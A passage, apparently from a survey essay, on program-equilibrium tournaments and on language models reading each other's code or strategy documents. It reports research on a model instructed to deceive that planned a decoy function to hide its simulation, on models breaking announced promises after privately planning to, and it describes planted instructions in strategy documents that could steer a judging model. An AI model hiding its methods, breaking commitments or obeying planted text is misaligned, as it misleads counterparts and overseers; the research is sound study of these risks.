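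Simulators did much better here than in 2013, but simulation may not fully explain the improvement. DavidMonRoBot played tit for tat against any opponent that ran simulations, and its author thought that tit for tat alone would have done about as well. A program that never simulated its opponents had the second-highest average score in the opening round.

### Programs of 240 characters

A later tournament, documented in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, accepted JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each program received both players' source code, its opponent's ID number, the moves so far and a function for running code. Match lengths were random, so nobody could plan a last-round defection. The organiser disqualified 20 of the 62 entries, mostly for coding errors or for altering variables that other programs could see.

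The winner, by an entrant called Multicore, scored 85 points. If all 42 programs had cooperated throughout, each would have scored 84. The program worked in three steps:

1. It simulated the opponent's next move.
2. It simulated the opponent's following two moves on the assumption that Multicore's program defected twice.
3. If the opponent would cooperate now and then punish both defections, it played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected.

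This directly tests whether the opponent would still cooperate with a defector, which PrudentBot tests only indirectly. The direct test is possible in a repeated game because a program can give its simulated opponent an invented history. Multicore avoided an infinite regress by giving the simulated opponent the source code of tit for tat instead of the program's own. An opponent that read the code carefully could therefore have behaved differently in the simulation and in the match.

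One entry tried to detect simulations. If another program simulated it with the official function, it shut down the tournament software, which got the other program disqualified. Multicore avoided disqualification by writing a separate simulation function that looked the same as a real match to the program being simulated.

The second-placed program, with 80 points, used hard-coded responses to particular opponents. Some people also submitted helpers, which cooperated with chosen programs and defected against the rest. Filan, who came third, realised too late that the best plan was to submit helpers for a likely winner and bet on it in the tournament's prediction market. Multicore's winning program had four helpers that Multicore hadn't arranged, but it would have won without them.

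### How to fool a program that parses code

Looking for words in an opponent's code is quick, and Filan considers it better than nothing when a program has little time or space. But a word can appear in a program without affecting what it does. The entry that came last in 2013 cooperated with selbram's defecting program because that program contained the word "quine". It also cooperated with DefectBot because the words "quine", "eval" and "thread" were all missing.

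In the Manifold tournament, a program cooperated by setting the variable `r` to 1. One entry, a text matcher, cooperated whenever its opponent's code contained the text `r = 1`. A later entry exploited this by starting with `r = 1` and then immediately giving `r` a new value, which was 0 (defection) against almost all the early entries, including the text matcher. The text matcher therefore cooperated with it in every game and got nothing, while the later entry came fourth overall.

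Before the 2013 tournament, forum members had thought up several attacks on more careful inspectors:

- One entrant planned to examine the first condition in each opponent's code. Someone proposed a program that starts with "if 1 equals 1, cooperate" but first redefines "equals" so that the answer is always no. The planned inspector would have caught this, because it traced every name back to its definition.
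- Another idea was to defect against any program that contains the symbol D, which a program must return in order to defect. But a program without a D could get one from its opponent, by simulating the opponent until it returned something other than C.
- A third was to cooperate with every program whose first 117 characters matched one's own. This would let people write the rest as they liked, including code that cancels the opening.

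CliqueBot avoids these problems because it compares the whole text, and an exact copy can't behave differently from the original when it receives the same input. A looser comparison would be less brittle, but it's safe only if the parts it ignores can't change the outcome. Howard's proposal to compare only the subroutine that plays the game has the same weakness if other code can override that subroutine.

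Several entrants brought up Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly answer a given question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is always the same. An inspector therefore can't be right about every program, but it can still be safe. Confusing code can stop FairBot from cooperating with a program that would have cooperated, but it can't make FairBot cooperate with a defector, whereas the text matchers relied on evidence that anyone could fake.

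People can also lie about their programs. One entrant in 2013 announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperated with CooperateBot, but submitted one that defected against exactly those programs.

### Can language models tell what a program will do?

A language model can read code for its meaning, which should make it harder to fool with a stray word. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 programs people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed the comments and replaced the programs' names, and in the hardest version replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

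| Model | Original code | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |

The better models evidently followed the logic of the code and didn't just recognise names such as "tit for tat". Today's much stronger models would presumably do better. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify than deterministic ones.

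The test covers only half of what an agent needs to know to decide whether to cooperate, though. CooperateBot and tit for tat both cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, so the test's right answer for both is yes. The agent also needs to know what its opponent would do after a defection. Also, nobody had written the 239 programs to deceive a reader.

### Language models that write and rewrite their programs

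In the main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight language model, write Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages:

1. Each model received the full record of earlier stages and, after the first stage, the program its opponent had used in the previous one.
2. It described a strategy in plain language, which the opponent never saw, and then turned the description into a program.
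3. The two programs played ten rounds. While playing, each could read its own code and the opponent's current code.
4. Both models saw the results and wrote new programs.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the 2014 tournament. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. The researchers gave each model one of three instructions: to maximise its score, to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or to maximise it using deception wherever that helped. They ran each combination ten times.

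All three types scored best when their opponent was the cooperative type. The other two exploited it moderately, and the deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents overall. GPT-4o, another language model, classified the strategies. The cooperative type mostly wrote defences against its opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of that program. The deceptive type tried to exploit its opponents most often and was the only one that regularly used feints.

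The programs made the most use of each other's code in the first stage, when the models had no earlier program to study. In later stages, the models read the opponent's previous program before writing their own, and the programs they wrote mostly responded to the opponent's moves rather than its code. More than 90% of these later strategies showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the code grew simpler as the models settled on variants of tit for tat, while in the Coin Game it grew more complex.

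So the cooperation in this experiment depended less on visible source code than the set-up might suggest. Tit for tat works by retaliating in later rounds, which it could do even if its opponent's code were hidden. It also isn't quite an equilibrium here, because the models knew that each game had ten rounds, and a program that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32 points against tit for tat instead of 30. A program that read its opponent's code could have looked for this last-round defection and punished it in advance, as the 2014 simulators did.

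Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated how a large population would change if types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. The paper describes these end points as approximate program equilibria, but the calculation doesn't fully support that description because it compares only three instructions and doesn't check whether some other program would earn more.

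### A program with a hidden plan

In one Coin Game match, a model with the deceptive instruction noticed that its opponent's program always used the same rule to head for a coin. It planned a program that would try out each of its own possible moves, work out the opponent's reply and choose the move with the best result. To hide this, the model planned to include a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move`, describe the method in a comment as a slightly improved rule of thumb, and avoid the word "simulation".

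The finished program was less deceptive than the plan. It had no decoy function and no misleading comment, perhaps because the coding instructions forbade comments. The function names were vague, but the loop that tries each move and predicts the reply was not hidden.

This program came closer to simulation than most, but it contained a copy of the rule from its opponent's previous program instead of running the opponent, so its predictions would fail if the opponent changed the rule.

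### Asking for cooperation between similar programs

In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just with exact copies. In each of ten matches, two separately written programs played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. Two separately written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected every time.

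Similarity may not have produced the cooperation. The instructions also advised the model to consider cooperating at first and to fall back on something like tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would cooperate in every round. The instructions suggested the kind of code analysis that failed in the forum tournaments, such as counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear. A defector could pass that check by repeating "COOPERATE" in a line that does nothing, but the experiment included no defectors.

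### Turning the cycle into a training method

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, turned a similar cycle of reading and rewriting into a training method. They reasoned that one neural network can't make much sense of another's millions of parameters, so they represented each agent's policy as source code and used a language model as an "approximate interpreter" of that code, which is a form of learned prediction.

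The method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, improves one agent's program at a time:

1. The other agents' programs stay fixed, and the language model reads them.
2. The model writes a program that should do well against them.
3. The program plays the game, which shows how much it earns. Automatic tests check that the code runs properly.
4. The model receives both results as written feedback and revises the program.
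5. The process then moves on to another agent.

Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a foraging task on a grid where agents have to work together. In a coordination game, the players mainly need to make choices that fit together. Success in these tasks is evidence that a language model can read a partner's program and adapt to it, but it is little evidence about whether the method would lead to cooperation when each side is tempted to defect.

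In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, repeatedly writing the best reply to the other agent's program might not lead to cooperation. If one agent starts with DefectBot, the best reply is to defect, and both agents keep defecting. If it starts with FairBot, the best reply is any program that cooperates with FairBot, and the simplest is CooperateBot. If the language model chose CooperateBot, the next best reply would be DefectBot, and both agents would end up defecting. Hutter's naive learners stopped cooperating in much the same way, by drifting towards programs that cooperate unconditionally. To prevent this, the training would have to reward a program for how it treats defectors, even when its current opponent isn't one.

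## What happens when language models read each other's instructions?

If a program asks a language model to read its counterpart's code, the model does the analysis. Glass (2026) argues in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that one may as well drop the program and have the model read a strategy document, which states in ordinary language how an agent will decide. Glass adds that outsiders can usually get only a description, not source code. Someone who investigates a company or a person, for example, ends up with a summary of how they tend to decide.

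### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

In an ordinary dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money between itself and a recipient, who has no say. In Glass's version the dictator has 60 units and two options. SHARE gives each player 30, and TAKE gives the dictator all 60. The dictator's decision can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy document.

Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Thirty units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. When the dictator shares, the dictator loses 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much. The gains from cooperation come entirely from the assumption that extra units are worth less. If 60 units were worth exactly twice as much as 30, sharing would only move value from one player to the other.

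Nine documents took part, and each was the dictator once against every document, including a copy of itself. That makes 81 decisions. Any two documents meet twice, with the roles swapped, and their combined payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Payoff to the first document | Second document shares | Second document takes |
|---|---|---|
| **First document shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **First document takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

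Taking earns 0.68 more whatever the other document does. But as in a program game, anyone who changes their document also changes what the others respond to. This matters only because the roles are swapped. A player who knew they would always be the dictator would lose nothing by taking every time, so the result fits poorly with Glass's motivating story, in which two civilisations of very unequal power meet.

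A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, made all 81 decisions. For each one, it received the rules, both documents and an instruction to follow only the dictator's strategy. The model had no payoff of its own and applied a strategy that someone else had written. The tournament can therefore show which documents are worth writing, but not whether a language model with its own goal would cooperate after reading its opponent's instructions.

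### The nine documents and their scores

The nine documents contain about 500 words in total. Generous ("I always SHARE") and Selfish ("I always TAKE") are prose versions of CooperateBot and DefectBot. The counts below include each document's match with its own copy.

| Document | Rule | Shares with | Gets a share from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
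| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, unless they are generous to selfish documents | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat a document that always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with documents that follow similar norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with documents that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
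| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's decisions depend in a non-trivial way on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Receiving a share raises a document's score by five times as much as giving one lowers it, so the score depends mostly on how many others share with that document. Selfish never lost points by sharing, but only Generous shared with it. Generous shared with every other document, but four of them did not share back.

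Selfish and the top three documents were the only ones that never shared with a document that took from them. Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence all shared with Cooperation coalition, which took from each of them. They test the recipient's general character, and Cooperation coalition passes because it cooperates with some documents, its copies share with each other, and its decisions depend on whom it faces. Mirror tests whether the recipient would share with Mirror, which is what matters for Mirror's own score.

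Six of the nine documents are weakly dominated, meaning another document does at least as well against every opponent in the pool and better against at least one. The exceptions are again the top three. Cooperation coalition dominates Selfish, so an author who thinks they might face any of the nine has no reason to submit Selfish. But if everyone else submits Selfish, no other document earns more, so everyone submitting Selfish is a bad equilibrium, like the one with two DefectBots.

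The order at the top could easily have been different. Cooperation coalition saves 0.68 by not sharing with each of five documents that Mirror shares with, or 3.38 in all, but it loses Chivalry's share, worth 3.43. One more document like Anti-exploiter in the pool would have put the coalition first. The finding that every conditional document beat both unconditional ones is more reliable, since the smallest gap is almost 5 points, but it still covers only nine documents. Glass chose them from documents that people had submitted to the tournaments and ones that AI models had proposed, and accepts that no document is best in general, just as no program is.

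### Punishing the generous or protecting them

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry differ on whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator such as CooperateBot or Generous, as do PrudentBot and FairBot. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous shares even with Selfish. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Chivalry's rule is the same as that of the first program above CooperateBot on the ladder that LaVictoire discussed.

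The two therefore take from each other, and each earns 4.11 instead of 6.87. Both documents lead to sharing with Mirror and punishing Selfish, and they differ only in how to treat a third party. Glass thinks failed first contact might look like this, with two enforcers of nearly the same moral code, each correctly seeing that the other breaks its rules. The loss is larger than it has to be because a dictator can only SHARE or TAKE. Glass estimates that it would be less than a tenth as large if a dictator could hold back just part of a share.

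Both norms deal with the drift that threatened a population of FairBots, in which unconditional cooperators spread unpunished until defectors can survive by exploiting them. The coalition stops the drift by penalizing generosity, while Chivalry penalizes those who exploit the generous. A document gains 0.68 by taking from a Generous document and loses 3.43 for each Chivalry document that then does not share with it. Exploitation therefore produces a net gain only if there are more than about five Generous documents for every Chivalry document.

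To see which norm would win, Glass modelled a large population in which documents that score well become more common. At each step, a document's share of the population becomes proportional to e^(20R), where R is its average payoff against the current mix. Glass ran this from 2,000 random starting mixes, and it always settled in one of two equilibria:

| | Enforcement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
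| **Starting mixes that end there** | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| **Final population** | Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, a third each | Mirror 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each |
| **What happens to Generous** | It dies out | It survives |

Enforcement has the advantage because in an even mix the coalition averages 6.556 per encounter and Chivalry 6.406. That lead of 0.15 multiplies the coalition's share relative to Chivalry's by e^3, or about 20, in the first step. Chivalry wins only if it starts with at least about 10% of the population plus 1.3 times the coalition's share. Conditional cooperators help it reach that level by sharing with it, while it takes from them because they would take from Generous. They die out once protection is established.

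Protection also works only if receiving a share adds more than four times as much to a document's payoff as giving one subtracts. Below that ratio, a coalition document that enters the protected population gains more by not sharing with four of its five kinds of member than it loses by not getting Chivalry's share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that FairBot and the other programs played, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its counterpart's by 3. The ratio is 3, so enforcement would be the only outcome. Enforcement is also the only outcome in Glass's game if about 11% of the authors care about everyone's total payoff instead of their own. Generous is a poor choice for these altruists, too, because it shares with exploiters and deters nobody. When Glass assumed that they all submit the same document, Generous gave the second-lowest total of the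 nine.

Almost every encounter in either equilibrium ends with both sides sharing, and total payoffs differ by only 0.3% between the two. Conflict between the norms reduces payoffs by far more than that. But the 80% and 20% figures were calculated from one table of 81 decisions, and real authors may not start from anything like a random mix.

### Would another judge decide the same way?

Glass had two more models judge all the matches. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions (97.5%), and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78 (96.3%). Sol and Fable agreed with each other on 93.8%. Some of this agreement was easy to reach because 18 of the decisions were made by Generous and Selfish, which ignore the recipient. All five disputed decisions were borderline classifications, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous to selfish documents.

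Even a few disputes can matter when scores are close. The judges disagreed about how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should treat each other, and the majority decided that Chivalry should take. If Chivalry had shared, Conditional cooperator would have gained 3.43 and won the tournament with 59.73.

### Why two Mirrors share

Mirror's document begins "I will treat you as you would treat me." It then instructs the judge to apply the recipient's strategy as if Mirror were the recipient. When two Mirrors meet, each one's choice depends on the other's. As with two programs that copy each other, the instructions are satisfied if both share or if both take, and the judge chose sharing.

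Glass prints the judge's reasoning from a related match between Mirror and Universalizability, in which the judge had to work out what a population of Mirrors would do. The judge reasoned that the situation was symmetric, that nothing in the strategy favoured taking, and that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate with each other. Glass defends this as a reading of the author's intent, since someone who writes such a document presumably wants it to cooperate with others like it.

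That is a sensible way to interpret a text, but the rule itself doesn't imply cooperation. Tit for tat cooperates with its copy because it has an explicit instruction to cooperate in the first round, and Mirror has no such instruction. FairBot cooperates with its copy because of Löb's theorem, and the ε-grounded FairBot does so because of the move it makes when it stops at random, so anyone can work out both results from the code. Mirror's result depends on a habit of the judge that isn't described in the document. A judge could have picked TAKE without misreading the text, and that one decision would have dropped Mirror from first place to a tie for third, with a score of 56.30.

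An author can remove the ambiguity by adding a line such as "if this reasoning goes in a circle, share." Chivalry avoids the circle by referring to a third document, Generous. To decide how to treat another Chivalry, the judge determines how that Chivalry would treat Generous, which depends on how Generous would treat a document that always shares. The chain ends there because Generous always shares.

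### The same kind of game without readable strategies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models make their own decisions without seeing each other's strategies. It tested six models in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. In the one-shot games, every model always defected, regardless of its size or whether it reasoned step by step.

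Glass cites CoopEval as reporting that stronger reasoners defect more readily in one-shot games, but Tewolde and colleagues were summarising earlier studies there. In their own experiment all the models defected, so they found no such difference. One of those earlier studies, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), examined the reasons models gave in games where each player can contribute to a common pool. Models that contributed less over time were 32 percentage points more likely to appeal to Nash equilibrium and 28 points more likely to appeal to the advantage of free-riding on others' contributions. Models that contributed more over time were 63 points more likely than the defectors to give cooperative reasons.

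But models don't defect in every setting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same prompt, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models cooperated about 70% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the one-shot games in four ways:

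- Repetition: the same players meet again and again, without knowing which round is the last.
- Reputation: players get new partners each round and can see what those partners did before.
- Mediation: a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect if only one does.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their actions. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever fails to clean up pays for the next cleaning service.

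Suppose each player in a game with FairBot's payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 promises to pay the other 2 if it defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, it earns 2, while defecting earns 1 instead of 3. Against a defector, it earns 1 instead of −1, while defecting still earns 0 because the two payments cancel.

Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repeating the game worked much less well once partners varied. All the mechanisms became more effective when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which high-scoring models spread, although this pressure normally favours defection in a plain one-shot game. The models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest, so they didn't need to care about their partners to cooperate.

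Mediation comes closest to a readable strategy, because everyone can read the mediator's plan in advance and the mediator carries it out. Glass proposes adding the judge to CoopEval, describing it as a mediator that has no plan of its own and only executes the conditions the players wrote. Glass also suggests that a model that defects against an opaque opponent would, by the same reasoning, cooperate conditionally if it could read the opponent's policy. The tournament doesn't support that, since its judge never chose whether to follow a document. A test would need models that play for their own payoffs, with and without access to each other's instructions.

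### Experiments that disclose part of an agent's instructions

There seems to be no published study in which live agents read each other's full system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The closest is an informal test by a developer, erenkaratas, described in *Experiment That Predicted How AI Agents Would Cooperate*. Two agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no, partial or full information about each other. They cooperated more with partial than with full information. With full information, the cooperative agent found a justification for abandoning its strategy. The developer's summary gives no numbers, so the result is mainly a reason to run a proper experiment.

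Researchers have also tested disclosing smaller pieces of information about the other agent. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer and a seller bargain, and each has a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. Each agent's prompt gives either the other's exact reservation price or only a range for it. In the four versions of the experiment, the exact price is given to both agents, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) disclosed only the other player's identity. It told models in a repeated public goods game that they were playing either against themselves or against "another AI agent", and which of these they were told affected how much they contributed.

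*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent earns credits by completing tasks, pays 10 credits of upkeep each round, and faces shutdown if its balance falls below 0. In one example, the agent has 9 credits and another agent has 20. It chooses between packages of tasks that pay the two of them different amounts. Perrault and Wilder vary what the agent knows about the other, such as whether they share the same weights and context. They also tell it whether the other agent will learn of its choice. If the other agent will never find out, hope of a returned favour can't explain generosity.

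In any experiment with visible instructions, an agent might cooperate because it cares about the other agent, shares its goals, or expects something back. An agent that helps its copies because they share its goals should stop when their interests diverge, while an agent that values the group itself should continue. Perrault and Wilder report that current models differ in which mechanism drives them, and warn that small changes in framing can alter the models' behaviour dramatically.

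Kundu and colleagues found that some of their models, including Gemini and Grok, cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The mention of similarity was enough, without any information about the counterpart. An experiment that shows agents each other's prompts should therefore also show some of them an irrelevant text of the same length, to check that they respond to what the prompt contains.

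### Misreading

Glass calls a strategy legible if readers classify it as its behaviour warrants. Legibility matters more in this game than good judgment. A document loses 0.68 if it gives one undeserved share, but a cooperative document loses 3.43 if one reader mistakes it for a selfish one.

Instructions written in prose should avoid the brittleness of CliqueBot, since a reader who understands a text can ignore differences in spacing or word order. The tournament didn't test this, because it used only one wording of each rule. It did show that prose brings a different problem, because language models vary in how they judge borderline cases. A proof-based program's author can predict that it will defect whenever it can't find a proof.

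A model can also refuse to read another's instructions. When Claude Fable 5 judged the matches, its cybersecurity filters blocked eight rounds, all involving Chivalry's harmless document, and Glass had to use Claude Opus 4.8 for those rounds. If an agent defects whenever it can't read its counterpart's instructions, a false alarm like this would make it defect against a harmless counterpart.

### Planted instructions

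A strategy document can contain text meant to steer its reader. For example, a document might tell its agent to take from everyone, then add a note that the correct result of evaluating it is SHARE, and a careless judge might follow the note. daniellc, in *daniellc s shortform*, expected this when proposing to rerun the 2013 tournament with prompts in place of code. The ideal entry would defect, but make any model that read it as the opponent's text treat it as an order to cooperate. The text matchers in the code tournaments had a similar weakness because they trusted words that had no effect on what a program did, but a planted instruction goes further by changing what the reader does.

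None of Glass's nine documents contains such an instruction, and the tournament also bans secret handshakes, which are agreed phrases that identify allies. The high agreement between judges was therefore measured only on honest texts. The judge's prompt provides some protection by marking off the recipient's document, presenting it as numbered lines and repeating that only the dictator's strategy counts.

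But the most successful strategies make that separation hard to keep. Mirror requires the judge to apply the recipient's strategy, and Chivalry requires it to adopt that strategy "as your own". Both require the judge to follow the recipient's text to some extent, so it has to distinguish a rule for deciding from an instruction aimed at the judge, and an attacker can blur the two. An ε-grounded FairBot also runs its counterpart's code, but it can do so in isolation and use only the resulting C or D. A language model, by contrast, reads both documents in the same context where it makes its decision.

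### Text that doesn't bind

In Glass's game, an agent can't show one document and act on another, because the judge computes the agent's decision from the document it shows. In other settings, an agent could do this.

Language models often don't do what they have announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models public promises in six one-shot games, then let them act privately. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of scenarios, and when they did, most of the models usually showed no sign in their reasoning that they had noticed. The figure somewhat overstates the problem because the researchers tested every possible combination of promises, including some that everyone would be better off breaking. The models might also treat promises they chose themselves differently.

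In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Three models played six games for ten rounds, and each wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could be completely honest in one game and almost never honest in another. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as mere talk, which led to a gap in payoffs that lasted from the first round to the tenth.

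Non-binding messages can still help when a game has later rounds. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the one without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The agents then retaliated out of step with each other, and from about round 20 they only defected. In the other game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one sent a message saying it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and they did. Agents in a one-shot game have no later round in which to repair a misunderstanding.

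Even an agent that honestly shows its full system prompt reveals only part of what determines its behaviour. The 25 models in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma had the same prompt, but some almost never cooperated while others cooperated more than two-thirds of the time. A prompt is closer to one input of a program than to its source code, so an agent reading it also needs to know which model will follow it.

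Agents could make their texts binding by giving them to someone they both trust, who runs the judge and carries out its decisions, as Cecile does for the two donors. They would also have to agree on the judge, because two honest Mirrors will share with each other only if the judge resolves the circularity in favor of sharing.

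## Do agents that prove and agents that simulate cooperate with each other?

People who write their programs separately may choose different methods, so a program that searches for proofs may meet one that simulates its counterpart. Each might cooperate with its own kind but fail to cooperate with the other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the main proof-based programs. But among eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, some simulators cooperate with a prover and others lose to it.

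### How a run can be a proof

If a program makes no random choices and stops after 500 steps, anyone who runs it can record what its memory holds after each step. Each line of the record follows from the one before by the rules of the programming language, and the last line gives the output. The record is therefore a proof of what the program does, and a computer can check it line by line. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin."

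Two programs that only simulate each other never prove anything, because their run never ends and so has no complete record. But two FairBots can have a finite proof that they cooperate, because a proof doesn't have to follow a program's steps.

A proof can also cover everything a randomized program might do, while a single simulation run shows only one possible outcome. Oesterheld notes that proofs about the ε-grounded FairBot need only two cases, one where its random bits make it cooperate outright and one where they don't. With ε = 1/32, one can use these cases to prove in PA that the program defects against DefectBot with probability exactly 31/32. A simulator would have to estimate that probability from many runs.

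Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation suits large neural networks better than proof does. The record of a single run would still be a proof of what the network does, but only for one input, and it would have to include billions of calculations.

### FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot

Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, and B the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Oesterheld derives mutual cooperation as follows:

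1. PA proves A → B. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, whatever its random bits are.
2. PA proves □B → A. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its counterpart cooperates.
3. PA proves □B → B. This joins line 2 to line 1.
4. PA proves B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.
5. FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with certainty.

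Each program earns 2. FairBot is unexploitable, so no program can earn 3 against it. Cooperating is the best reply to the ε-grounded FairBot as long as ε is at most 2/3. Under that condition, the pair is a program equilibrium. According to Oesterheld, this is because playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

This derivation doesn't depend on the random stop. A program that always simulated its counterpart and copied its move would also cooperate with FairBot, and it would halt because FairBot never runs its counterpart. The match also needs far fewer runs than one between two ε-grounded FairBots, which takes about 40 on average at ε = 0.05. FairBot searches for a proof once in the real match and at most once more inside its counterpart's simulation. Each search could take very long, though, and the simulator has to wait for one of them to finish.

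Oesterheld assumes an unlimited proof search, but the same steps hold for DupocBot at every search budget. By Critch's bounded theorem, DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot therefore also cooperate when the budget is large enough.

A simulator can run a prover without understanding its code, but a prover has to understand the simulator's code. If a neural network had learned to behave exactly like the ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot's proof would still exist only if PA could establish line 1 from the network's weights. DupocBot would probably find no proof within its budget and defect, and the network would copy that defection. Filan suggests a program that tries to prove that cooperation will happen and simulates the other agent if it can't. This program could still cooperate with the network, but its code would be longer and harder for other provers to analyse.

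### Which other pairs cooperate

CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its counterpart's. It can prove this about the ε-grounded FairBot directly from that agent's code, without Löb's theorem, so it cooperates.

The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Both programs therefore get the same payoffs as if PrudentBot were DefectBot.

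Oesterheld fixes this by having PrudentBot search for a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε. With θ = 0.9, for example, they cooperate if ε is 0.1 or less. A proof about the probability has no sampling error, unlike the same test done by simulation.

PrudentBot's programmer has to choose θ without knowing the counterpart's ε. A low θ is fairly safe, because PrudentBot still requires a proof that its counterpart cooperates with it. The only drawback is that PrudentBot earns 2 instead of 3 against some counterparts that often cooperate with defectors.

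Oesterheld proves that, under these conditions, FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another and with their own copies, and that every such pair is a program equilibrium. Of the cooperative programs he considers, only CliqueBot defects against these four, because their text differs from its own. They defect in return, except that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε.

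Oesterheld doesn't discuss CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its counterpart defects, but similar reasoning shows that it and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. CupodBot can't prove that the ε-grounded FairBot defects, since there is always at least an ε chance that it cooperates. CupodBot therefore cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies it. This time the random stop is essential. If ε were 0, a proof that the copying program defects would make CupodBot defect and the copying program do the same, so by Löb's theorem both would defect. They would also usually defect if CupodBot needed only a proof that its counterpart defects with probability at least 1 − ε.

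### Eight programs in one table

Duclaux and colleagues worked out every match among eight programs, using the same payoffs as here. Two are constant, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and two are provers, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four are simulators:

- TitForTatBot cooperates if its counterpart cooperates with CooperateBot. It is the program one step above CooperateBot on the ladder that LaVictoire discussed.
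- DBot cooperates if its counterpart defects against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates if its counterpart cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot cooperates if its counterpart defects against DefectBot and also cooperates with either CooperateBot or MirrorBot, a helper program that copies whatever its own counterpart does to it.

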